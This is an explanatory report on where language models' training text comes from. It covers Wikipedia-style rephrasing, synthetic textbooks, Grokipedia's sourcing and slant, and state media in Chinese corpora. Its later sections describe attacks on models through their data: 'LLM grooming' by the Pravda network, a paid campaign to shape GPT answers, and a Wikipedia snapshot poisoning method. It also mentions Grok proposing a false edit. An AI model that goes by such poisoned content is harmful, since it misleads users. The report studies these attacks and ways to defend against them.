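Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in Wikipedia's style to test quality classifiers, but developers also rewrite pages this way to produce training text. This is a form of rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites a document in another style and developers train on the result, usually alongside original web text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic (machine-written) text for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion by rephrasing web pages. The largest Trinity model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

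Training on rephrased web text often raises a model's benchmark scores, though Wikipedia's style has helped less than question-and-answer formats. The model that rephrases the text can invent details or turn a hesitant remark into a confident statement, and developers have rarely measured how often this happens.

### How a page becomes encyclopedic text

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, described a procedure that NVIDIA and others later adapted:

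1. Take a passage from C4, a web corpus cleaned with simple rules. The researchers limited each example to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information in the rewrite.
2. Give it to Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model that follows instructions, and ask for a paraphrase "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". Other prompts asked for words a toddler would understand, obscure scholarly language, or questions and answers.
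3. Delete leftover phrases such as "Here's a paraphrase".
4. Mix the rewritten text with the original text in equal amounts, so that the trained model can still cope with typos and messy writing.

The web page supplies the information, so the rewriting model needs little stored knowledge of the subject. Rephrasing therefore takes less compute than having a large model write new text from memory.

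NVIDIA used almost the same prompt on a far larger scale for its Nemotron-CC corpus. *Nemotron-CC* describes applying the Wikipedia prompt to the pages with the lowest quality scores, to remove errors and clutter while keeping useful information. The prompt turned 403 billion tokens from these pages into 336 billion tokens of rewritten text, and it produced another 373 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages. Four more prompts turned the high-scoring pages into about 1.16 trillion tokens of questions and answers, condensed versions, textbook-like passages and lists of facts.

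The Wikipedia-style text alone therefore came to about 709 billion tokens, roughly 190 times the encyclopedic text available for *Olmo 3*. A developer who runs out of encyclopedia articles can now produce as much text in the same style as the computing budget allows.

Rephrasing also changes which pages enter a corpus and how much weight they have. A low-scoring page that an ordinary filter would discard can enter in rewritten form. A high-scoring page can appear in five new versions as well as the original, which gives its claims more weight even if the developers never repeat a document. Yandex's model learned facts better from new wordings than from more epochs, and rewording may also make mistakes easier to learn.

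Other developers can then reuse the rewritten text. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model pretrained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's synthetic text.

### Whether the encyclopedic style helps

Maini and colleagues reported that adding rephrased text made pretraining about three times faster. Their models with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, against 47.4% for a model trained on the same C4 text without the rewrites. The rewrites in that comparison were questions and answers, but the researchers also tested Wikipedia's style in a smaller experiment, using 35 billion tokens of C4 text and training each model for 150 billion tokens.

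| Training text | General understanding | Specialised knowledge | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 46.2 | 42.4 | 36.0 |
| C4 and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 46.7 | 40.8 | 36.5 |
| C4 and questions and answers | 48.4 | 45.0 | 41.4 |

The Wikipedia-style rewrites barely changed the first average and lowered the second. The entire drop came from one set of biomedical questions. It may be due to chance, because a model trained only on Wikipedia-style rewrites did better on those questions than the C4 model. Most of the gain came from the question-and-answer format, which closely resembles the tests.

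NVIDIA had better results with Wikipedia's style. It trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, replacing the low-quality pages in one model's data with Wikipedia-style rewrites. The average score over ten tests rose from 52.5 to 54.0 with the rewrites. Another model, trained without rewrites on many repeats of the best pages and fewer poor ones, scored 55.8, so choosing better pages helped more than rewriting poor ones in this experiment. Replacing half of those repeats with rewrites in several styles raised the score to 56.7.

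*RePro* (2025) gives a stronger result for rewriting poor pages. It trained a rewriter to stay faithful to the original, then compared a model that used rewritten text with one that made four passes over the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion. Total computation was the same for both, including the computation used for rewriting. The model that used rewritten text did better in all five groups of tasks.

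Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of styles in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. For each style, half of the training text was synthetic and half was original web text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had graded 4 or 5.

| Training text | Average of 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
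| High-scoring FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 |
| With question-and-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| With tables and a question about each | 14.8 |
| With mathematical word problems | 15.3 |
| DCLM web text only | 13.8 |

Wikipedia-style rewrites scored higher than the pages they came from but slightly lower than DCLM, the web corpus from the DataComp-LM project (13.1 against 13.8). That gap is not decisive, because scores varied by up to about half a point between repeated runs. The advantage of the more structured formats is clearer.

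Some of that advantage probably comes from practice with the format of the tests. The table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, while scores on tests of everyday common sense fell. Niklaus and colleagues warn that resemblance to benchmark formats is different from general data quality. Their results therefore don't show that a page becomes more informative or more accurate when a model turns it into a table.

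### Synthetic textbooks

Developers can also ask a model to write a textbook from scratch, an approach that Microsoft's phi models made well known. As Maini and colleagues point out, the early phi models did as well as larger models on certain tasks, but their developers relied on GPT-3.5 to write billions of tokens and gave little detail about how. It was also hard to tell whether the models did well because the text was good or because the developers had chosen topics close to the tests.

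A synthetic textbook depends much more on what the generating model knows than rewritten web text does, because no web page supplies the facts. The developers of the later phi-4 model argued that such text particularly helps reasoning, but acknowledged weak factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination, meaning fluent but invented claims.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared synthetic textbooks with rephrased web pages. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They made the textbooks by giving Mistral 7B starting points from Common Crawl and prompting it to write chapters with explanations, examples and exercises. They measured loss on a broad range of English text that included encyclopedia articles, papers and forum posts.

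Models trained only on the textbooks did notably worse than models trained on raw web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds did not. In the smaller runs, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Niklaus and colleagues found that Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic textbooks and similar text, scored 10.3 in their tests, below even the high-scoring FineWeb pages in the table above.

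### How much synthetic text to use

In most of these experiments, mixing original and synthetic text has worked better than using synthetic text alone, but the best proportion varies a lot. Kang and colleagues found that models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least in longer runs. They put the best share of Wikipedia-style text at about 30%. That figure is rough because their detailed search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between, although their main experiments had included 33%.

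Niklaus and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text from 10% to 90% and got the best scores with 60% to 80%. The two groups probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Kang's group measured how well a model predicts ordinary human writing, which should favour training on more of it. Niklaus's group tested models on benchmarks, many of which consist of questions, and trained them on synthetic text full of questions and answers. A developer needs to decide what the model should be good at before applying either percentage.

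Model size may also matter. Kang's group found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well, but the group had to extrapolate this result to models as large as the leading ones.

Both groups agree that a very large rewriter is unnecessary. Kang's group found that text from a rewriter with 8 billion parameters worked at least as well as text from one with 70 billion. Niklaus's group put the useful limit at about 1 billion. Smaller rewriters need much less computation, but developers who optimise for benchmark scores may end up using models that make more mistakes.

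One comparison shows how weak the link between scores and correctness can be. When researchers asked two models to turn web pages into mathematical problems, Qwen 3 always produced both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Training on SmolLM2's text still led to better scores, apparently because the text was more varied.

### What rewriting does to a claim

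Suppose the retired painter writes that he thinks his town banned lead paint in 1971 but might be misremembering. A Wikipedia-style rewrite could easily turn this into "The town banned lead paint in 1971." The rewrite drops his doubt and the sign that the claim is one man's memory. If the extractor had kept his user name and the date of the post, the rewriter might remove those too. The model would then train on a sentence that looks just like one from an encyclopedia, and a quality classifier would probably score it higher than the original.

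The examples that Maini and colleagues published contain several such changes. In one original, a food blogger who loves tomatoes left them off a burger because they sometimes get in the way of other flavours. The rewrite omits the blogger and keeps only the general advice that tomatoes "may overpower other flavors". In another example, a survey's promise to save answers anonymously became a weaker promise to keep them confidential.

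Other changes add information. The original burger recipe, as printed, ends before any cooking, but the rewrite gives cooking times for the turkey. A garbled page about cars contained the fragment "We have 4,850,420", which the rewrite turned into 4,850,420 listings for a single 2015 model. The same page attributed a rating to "The", with the rest of the name missing, and the rewriter filled in "The Car Connection", which may well be right.

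To check whether rewriting preserved meaning, the researchers turned the original and rewritten texts into vectors and found that the pairs were very similar. Similar vectors can show that a rewrite stays on the subject, but they are a poor test of individual facts, because two sentences that differ only in a year can have nearly identical vectors.

Longer documents can also lose content when they are rewritten. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes turning whole web pages into Wikipedia articles that averaged 708 tokens, against 1,243 for the originals. NVIDIA had noticed the same tendency to oversimplify, so its developers divided pages into segments of under 512 tokens, and the rewrites kept about 83% of the original length. But a rewriter that handles each segment separately can't use the rest of the page. If the painter corrects the year at the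 end of a long thread, the mistake and the correction may be in different segments.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz criticise the earlier projects for setting no explicit limits on what the rewriter could change. This is true of the Wikipedia-style prompts, but some of NVIDIA's other prompts did forbid adding or altering details. NVIDIA's developers used the Wikipedia-style prompt, their least restrictive, on the lowest-scoring pages. They state that they did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate or faithful to the originals. When they replaced low-quality pages with rewrites, the score on MMLU, the academic exam, fell from 48.2 to 47.1 even though the average rose. They suggest that declines like this may come from misinformation added by the rewriter, though a one-point drop between two runs is weak evidence for that.

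### Measurements of added errors

Three works from 2026 measured errors in synthetic text more directly:

- **Reformatted web pages.** *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 documents. Its reformatted versions were faithful to the original only 34.8% of the time. Further training that rewarded quality alone raised this to 55.0%, and adding a reward for faithfulness raised it to 96.1%.
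- **Medical text.** The researchers behind *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) had a language model compare 501 rewritten texts with their sources, then read every pair it had flagged for invented facts. Most of the flags were correct. Given a thin or messy source, the rewriter could invent a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed the meaning of a guideline on prescribing.
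- **New documents based on real ones.** *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that reads a real document and writes a different one on a related subject. A language model judged 10,000 of the results and found factual errors in 15.1%. When the developers used more real text to build the system, the share fell to 8.7%, which was still higher than in real documents.

These results show that a rewriter can add many errors and that training can greatly reduce them. They don't give a general error rate for Wikipedia-style rewriting, because the models, tasks and definitions differed. The 96.1% in the first test may also be inflated, since the developers had trained the model to do well on similar measures. The medical audit covered specialist text, and because it had no separate category for lost hedges, it gives examples of them but not a rate.

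None of the three checked whether false claims on the original pages survived rewriting. A faithfulness test would count a repeated error, such as a wrong year, as a success because the rewrite matches the original page.

A rewriter might correct some mistakes instead. Maini and colleagues suggested this to explain why their best score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was so much higher than the score from C4 text alone. But their comparison of styles gives this little support. If the rewriter had corrected misconceptions, the Wikipedia-style text should have helped too, but it raised the score by only half a point, while questions and answers raised it by more than five. The format is a more likely explanation. A rewriter that changes pages to match what it learned in training could also introduce errors, such as replacing the painter's correct year with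 the encyclopedia's wrong one.

### Synthetic textbooks in the classifier's examples

Machine-written reference text can also influence which human-written pages get into a corpus. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a Chinese model small enough to run on phones and laptops, documents how this works:

1. The developers collect candidates for the high-quality set. To test each one cheaply, they add it to the last part of a small model's training and see whether benchmark scores improve.
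2. The candidates that pass become positive examples for a fastText classifier. They include real educational materials, web pages that a language model graded highly, instructions with answers, and "LLM-synthesized textbook-style content". The negative examples come from ordinary web corpora.
3. The classifier scores more text, and the developers use the documents it labels good or bad to train the next version.
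4. The final classifier selects web pages for training. It also selects pages as starting material for new synthetic text, some of which has the structure of a textbook, with explanations, summaries and exercises.
5. The developers add the new synthetic text to the starting material for the next round of generation.

The report does not describe text from step 5 being added to the classifier's training examples, so the documented process is two connected loops rather than a single closed one. Still, machine-written textbooks help define good text for the classifier, and the text it selects helps determine what the next textbooks contain. The earlier DataComp-LM classifier was also trained on machine-written answers, but not in repeated rounds.

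If language models write textbooks in a recognisable style, a classifier could give a page in that style a higher score regardless of how well it explains anything. This is only an inference from how such classifiers work.

The method produced better training data by the usual measure. Models with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 45.9 on English tests after training on the selected text, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for unfiltered FineWeb. Testing each set of examples on a real model offers some protection against sets that harm benchmark scores, but not against errors that no benchmark covers.

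Developers outside the company also use text selected by the classifier. *KORMo* lists 793 billion tokens of web text selected this way, alongside NVIDIA's rewritten text.

### Machine-written articles in Wikipedia

Wikipedia itself contained machine-written text long before modern language models. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated content, Wikipedia's first bot wrote articles from US census results. Bots have written more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, one user automatically generated more than a million articles of disputed quality.

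Older bots typically inserted database entries into sentence templates. Their articles can be dull and repetitive, but most of their errors come from the database or the template. A language model can write varied articles on almost any subject and invent parts of them, which makes its errors harder to find.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early estimate of how common such articles were. They used two programs that try to detect machine-written text and adjusted them to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. The programs flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles and smaller shares of those in German, French and Italian. The flagged articles were often of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

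Brooks and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. Even if one percentage point of the 5% consisted of false positives, about 4% of new English Wikipedia articles were machine-written. The share of all Wikipedia text was certainly much smaller. The estimate is from 2024, and language models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to the share today.

Machine-written Wikipedia articles can enter a corpus more easily than other machine-written pages when developers add Wikipedia separately without scoring its quality, as they did for *Olmo 3*. In editions where bots wrote most of the articles, those articles could also affect which web pages enter the corpus, because a filter like CCNet's would learn partly from the bots' templates.

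## Machine-written encyclopedias and mass-published news sites

Anyone with a language model and web hosting can now publish authoritative-looking text in bulk where crawlers can find it. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, had more than 6 million articles by August 2026. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Chatbots have cited both, mostly after finding the pages through a web search while answering. There is much less public evidence that either has changed what a model learned in pretraining.

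### Lookup and training

A claim on a web page can reach a chatbot's answer through lookup or training. In lookup, the chatbot queries a search engine and gives the model text from some of the results, which the model uses to write an answer, usually with links. In training, the page has to pass through the whole pipeline months earlier, and the model then answers from what it learned.

Suppose an online encyclopedia gives the wrong year for a town's ban on lead paint. A chatbot that looks up the article may repeat the mistake the same day, but it can give the right year as soon as somebody corrects the article. A model that learned the wrong year in training will probably keep giving it after the correction, until its developers train it again, and nothing in its answer will show where the year came from.

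Counts of chatbot citations measure how often chatbots look up a source when answering. They can't show whether a model trained on that source, and a source that chatbots never cite could still have influenced their training. In a conversation for Lawfare, Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, asked whether Grokipedia's text was getting into training data or search data, and what affects people's opinions in the short term.

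### How Grokipedia copied Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025. Its model, Grok, wrote or adapted the articles. Musk, who had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, called the new encyclopedia "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe", as quoted in Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. He said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", according to Adair (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*.

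Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared Grokipedia with English Wikipedia using nearly all of the 885,279 articles Grokipedia had at launch. That was about 12% as many as Wikipedia had, but the matching Wikipedia articles received roughly 69% of Wikipedia's page views. A notice on 56% of the Grokipedia articles said that the content was adapted from Wikipedia.

To measure the overlap, the researchers cut each article into short passages, turned them into vectors and compared them with passages from the matching Wikipedia article. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. These scores don't mean that Grok copied 90% or 77% of the text, because even unrelated articles get fairly high scores. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) reported an average of 0.79 for 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subject and about 0.62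 for mismatched pairs. The two analyses may have used different vectors, so the comparison is rough.

Grokipedia copied some Wikipedia text exactly. Its article on an Indian power station opened with the same words as Wikipedia's, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", but had no notice crediting Wikipedia.

Deduplication should remove much of this copied text but leave the articles that Grok rewrote heavily. Those articles also have the weakest sourcing, so the Grokipedia articles left in a cleaned corpus could be worse sourced on average than those on the site. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real corpus.

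### Sources and mistakes

Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often discussed, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis used these ratings to compare citations.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
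| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice and their Wikipedia counterparts | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Wikipedia has an obvious advantage in a test based on its own editors' rules, but the researchers got a similar result with reliability scores from outside Wikipedia. Sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he carried out the study independently.

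The figures for whole articles exaggerate the gap somewhat. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, so each article has more chances to include a bad one. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither, but these were a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations. Grokipedia also relied more on academic sites, which made up 19 of its 100 most-cited sources, compared with two for Wikipedia.

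The gap was wider on disputed subjects. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes Mantzarlis's finding that nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics cited blacklisted sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. She also found that her own entry originally included the false claim that her research team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

Adair, a journalism professor who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's articles about himself. One 5,600-word article, labeled as fact-checked by Grok, contained 32 errors. Only seven looked purely invented. Another article attributed to him the career of a baseball coach with the same name. Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors. Even so, he thought Grokipedia was good at finding details and context that Wikipedia lacked.

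Entries about two people are too few to estimate an error rate, but those two people could check personal details that an outside reader might easily believe. A quality classifier would probably score even the baseball article well, because it reads like an encyclopedia entry.

### Political slant

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares biographies of American politicians in the two encyclopedias. A classifier estimates, for each sentence, the probability that the writer supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the writer supports liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second.

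In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by 0.126 on average. For 590 Democrats, the average difference was almost zero. But that average hid differences between Democrats. When the researchers repeated the comparison in November, they matched 1,022 politicians to a left–right score based on their votes in Congress, where negative numbers are more liberal. The difference in lean was roughly

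shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The line crosses zero at a score of about −0.3. Grokipedia tended to move the biographies of Democrats more liberal than this further left, and those of more moderate Democrats to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates each politician's position instead of favouring a party. That seems mostly right, although the formula still predicts a rightward shift for a politician in the exact centre.

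They also checked whether Grokipedia helped politicians Musk had supported. In races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000, Republican biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 in similarly contested races without its money. The groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the test can rule out a large extra bias but not a small one.

The main weakness is the classifier, which can't distinguish a writer who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's views. When Grokipedia introduces an abortion law signed by Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, it calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier estimates a probability close to 1 that the writer of this sentence supports conservatives, and close to 0 for Wikipedia's version. Koch and Posztos treat the phrase as slanted framing, but a reader could also take it as a fair description of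 DeWine's record.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government, drawn from a database covering 177 countries. The models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as having more bias, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

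The ranking is more convincing than the percentages, because the models' standards for neutrality differed widely. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, which could have favoured Wikipedia, but most ratings stayed the same when the researchers removed the definition for a sample of 100 pairs.

Wikipedia's articles tended to favour socially liberal politicians, while Grokipedia favoured economically right-wing politicians and was harder on socially liberal ones. A developer who gives both extra weight won't necessarily get a balanced account, especially since much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia.

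### Five months without edits

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also proposed many changes of its own. On January 31, 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, it suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, although he was mentioned several times in a batch released the day before.

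Grokipedia then stopped processing edits. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) noticed that suggestions had been waiting for weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple fact, that Musk's SpaceX had gone public in June. Other users had already suggested the same edit, and their requests were also still waiting.

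They looked at 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found 13,002 stuck suggestions and no decisions from the previous three months. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24, and the main text hadn't changed on any of them. This is strong evidence of a general halt, because it affected both popular and obscure pages and stopped the model's own edits as well as readers' suggestions.

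Grokipedia's public edit log was also unreliable. The site appears to have rewritten its articles in bulk on March 14, which broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they referred to. The log then showed some accepted edits as rejected, even when the changes were still in the article.

Activity resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report from September 30, said that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions again. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date.

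The halt probably mattered more for lookup than for training. A chatbot that consulted Grokipedia in August could give an answer that was four months old. A pause makes less difference to a training corpus, which always captures pages as they were at some earlier date. Uncorrected errors are more of a concern for training, since crawls in May and September would both have collected them.

### How often chatbots cite it

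Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking web traffic, counted citations in its database of AI answers. In March 2026, Law reported 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode cited Grokipedia most often.

Chatbots cited Grokipedia far less often than Wikipedia, but they cited it a lot for a site with so few readers. Ahrefs estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as much traffic as Grokipedia. Relative to that traffic, chatbots cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

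The count covers the prompts Ahrefs collects, which may differ from what people usually ask, so it doesn't show how many real conversations include Grokipedia. A citation also doesn't mean the answer repeated a mistake. Search rankings seem to explain part of the pattern. Google's AI Overviews, which draw heavily on ordinary search results, rarely cited Grokipedia, and Law suggests this was because Grokipedia ranked poorly in those results.

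None of this is evidence about training. Vlahos and colleagues mention future models training on Grokipedia only as a possibility. Grokipedia's articles would probably pass the usual filters, but developers can exclude them all by blocking one web domain. Outsiders can't tell whether the leading companies have done so.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, often in machine translation. It publishes in dozens of languages, and very little of its content is original. It reportedly published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

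The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network might be writing for machines. Its sites were awkward to use and seemed to have few readers, yet they published an enormous amount of text. The group called the suspected strategy "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text in bulk in the hope that language models will be trained on it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots tested on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network had repeated them in about a third of 450 answers. Fifty-six answers linked directly to Pravda articles containing the false claims. NewsGuard also quoted an American propagandist in Moscow who had said that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the people behind Pravda had adopted it.

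Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less repetition in a study for the *Harvard Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They asked four chatbots a broader set of questions and collected 416 answers. About 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references were concentrated in answers to narrow questions that better outlets had hardly covered. The researchers attributed them to "data voids", subjects on which a search returns few reliable pages.

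The choice of questions can explain much of the difference. NewsGuard tested false stories that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. Its result shows how chatbots respond to questions about those stories, while the lower figures from Alyukov and colleagues are probably closer to what an ordinary user would have encountered. Both groups tested chatbots from 2025, so neither result describes the models in use at the end of 2026.

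The data-void explanation also doesn't settle whether the network is trying to influence chatbots, because a publisher that issues 10,000 articles a day will sometimes be the only source on an obscure rumour, whether or not it planned to be. The explanation is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the problem is a shortage of good pages, reliable outlets can help by publishing short corrections, and chatbot companies can warn users when the only available source is poor.

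These findings are again mainly about what chatbots look up. A link to a recent article shows that a chatbot found it through search. To test for an effect of training, researchers could turn search off and ask about claims that appeared almost nowhere except on Pravda sites. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their corpus contains the network's articles.

The network's size alone is a poor guide to its effect on training. Even if all 3.6 million articles had reached the *Olmo 3* pool of 9.7 billion web documents, they would have made up less than 0.04% of it. An English-only filter would have removed most of them, and deduplication would have removed repeated text in the same language. In a multilingual corpus, though, translations of one story could all stay, because deduplication doesn't treat them as copies. Developers can also block the sites, as Bergmanis,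 Kronis and colleagues did with domains linked to Russian propaganda (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

A source can make up a small share of the whole corpus but a large share of its documents on one subject. If ten of the 9.7 billion documents mention a rumour about a Ukrainian official and nine of them come from Pravda, then Pravda supplies most of the corpus's coverage of that rumour. Only training experiments can show how many such pages it takes to change a model's answers.

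### A disclosed government contract

At least one government has openly paid for this kind of work. In September 2025, the American firm Clock Tower X registered under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign governments to disclose that work. Its filing described a $6 million contract for work on behalf of Israel. The tasks included creating websites and other content to influence how GPT models present topics in conversation.

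The filing is better evidence of intent than anything public about Pravda, whose aim researchers have had to infer from the sites themselves, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded. The stated goal could also apply to either lookup or training. A new website can appear in search results within days, while any effect on pretraining would come only after a crawl and a new model. A client who wanted results during a short contract would therefore have more reason to aim at lookup.

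### Short-lived edits to Wikipedia

Someone may be able to get a false claim into a training corpus by adding it to a source that developers already trust, without creating a new website. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this possibility in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Wikipedia's editors remove most vandalism quickly, so a reader is unlikely to see a false edit. But many developers download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation makes on a regular schedule, instead of collecting articles from the live site. Carlini and colleagues showed that a snapshot could include a false edit even if editors soon removed it from the live article. The false version would then remain in the snapshot and in every corpus built from it.

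The false claim would reach only models trained on the snapshot, since a chatbot that looked up the Wikipedia article an hour later would find the corrected text. The evidence on Grokipedia and Pravda, by contrast, mostly concerns chatbots looking things up. Some developers also add Wikipedia to their training data without a quality filter or repeat it, so a bad sentence in a snapshot could skip the usual checks or be trained on more than once.

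The researchers demonstrated a weakness in the process but did not find that anybody had used it to alter a model. One false sentence may have no measurable effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. They proposed making snapshot times less predictable, or holding each snapshot back long enough for editors to find bad changes, then removing those changes before release. Either remedy would also catch some ordinary vandalism. A delay of a few days would make little difference to developers, since they often train on text that is already months old.

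## State media in training data and its measured effect

The evidence on Grokipedia and the Pravda network mostly concerns pages that chatbots look up, but researchers have also tried to measure the effect of training on government-controlled news. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* that government control of the press already affects the answers American chatbots give about politics. Five of the studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers use the term "state-coordinated media" for news that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it.

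### Government text in a Chinese corpus

The researchers started with about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a cleaned web collection that Stability AI also used.

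To find copied text, the researchers listed every run of five words in each document and measured the overlap between documents by cosine similarity, which is 0 for documents with no runs in common and 1 for identical ones. Two documents that each contain 500 distinct runs and share 100 of them have a similarity of 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, which was the cutoff for a match. Two research assistants read pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

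About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, matched. Among pages that mention certain leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

The researchers found about 41 times as many pages containing government text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but they counted government text wherever somebody had copied it and Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they matched Wikipedia's articles in the same way, 0.13% of pages matched, so the fairer ratio is about 12. If developers also add Chinese Wikipedia separately, one pass over its 1.4 million articles would add fewer documents than the 3.1 million government matches, but three passes would add more.

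Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese pages. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's, and one for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the official text. The researchers think official wording spreads mostly because people across the Chinese internet reuse it. Blocking every state outlet would therefore leave most of it in the training data. Deduplicating whole pages would probably leave much of it too, because pages that share only a few passages aren't near-copies.

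### Phrases that models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for memorised text in model outputs. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted a continuation as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn it into the real ending.

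The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Lowering the limit to 20% of the characters roughly halved the rates. The figures don't measure how much state media the models trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise.

The researchers checked whether official slogans were simply easy to guess by looking up how the same openings continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated phrases had a single ending there, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the official phrases should have been harder to guess.

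This is good evidence that the models' training data included official wording, and weaker evidence that it included the newspapers, since the same wording could have come from the biotech company's site. But the models also reproduced some three-sentence passages chosen at random from scripts that many newspapers had printed, which suggests that the training data contained at least some of the articles.

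### Training a model on scripted news

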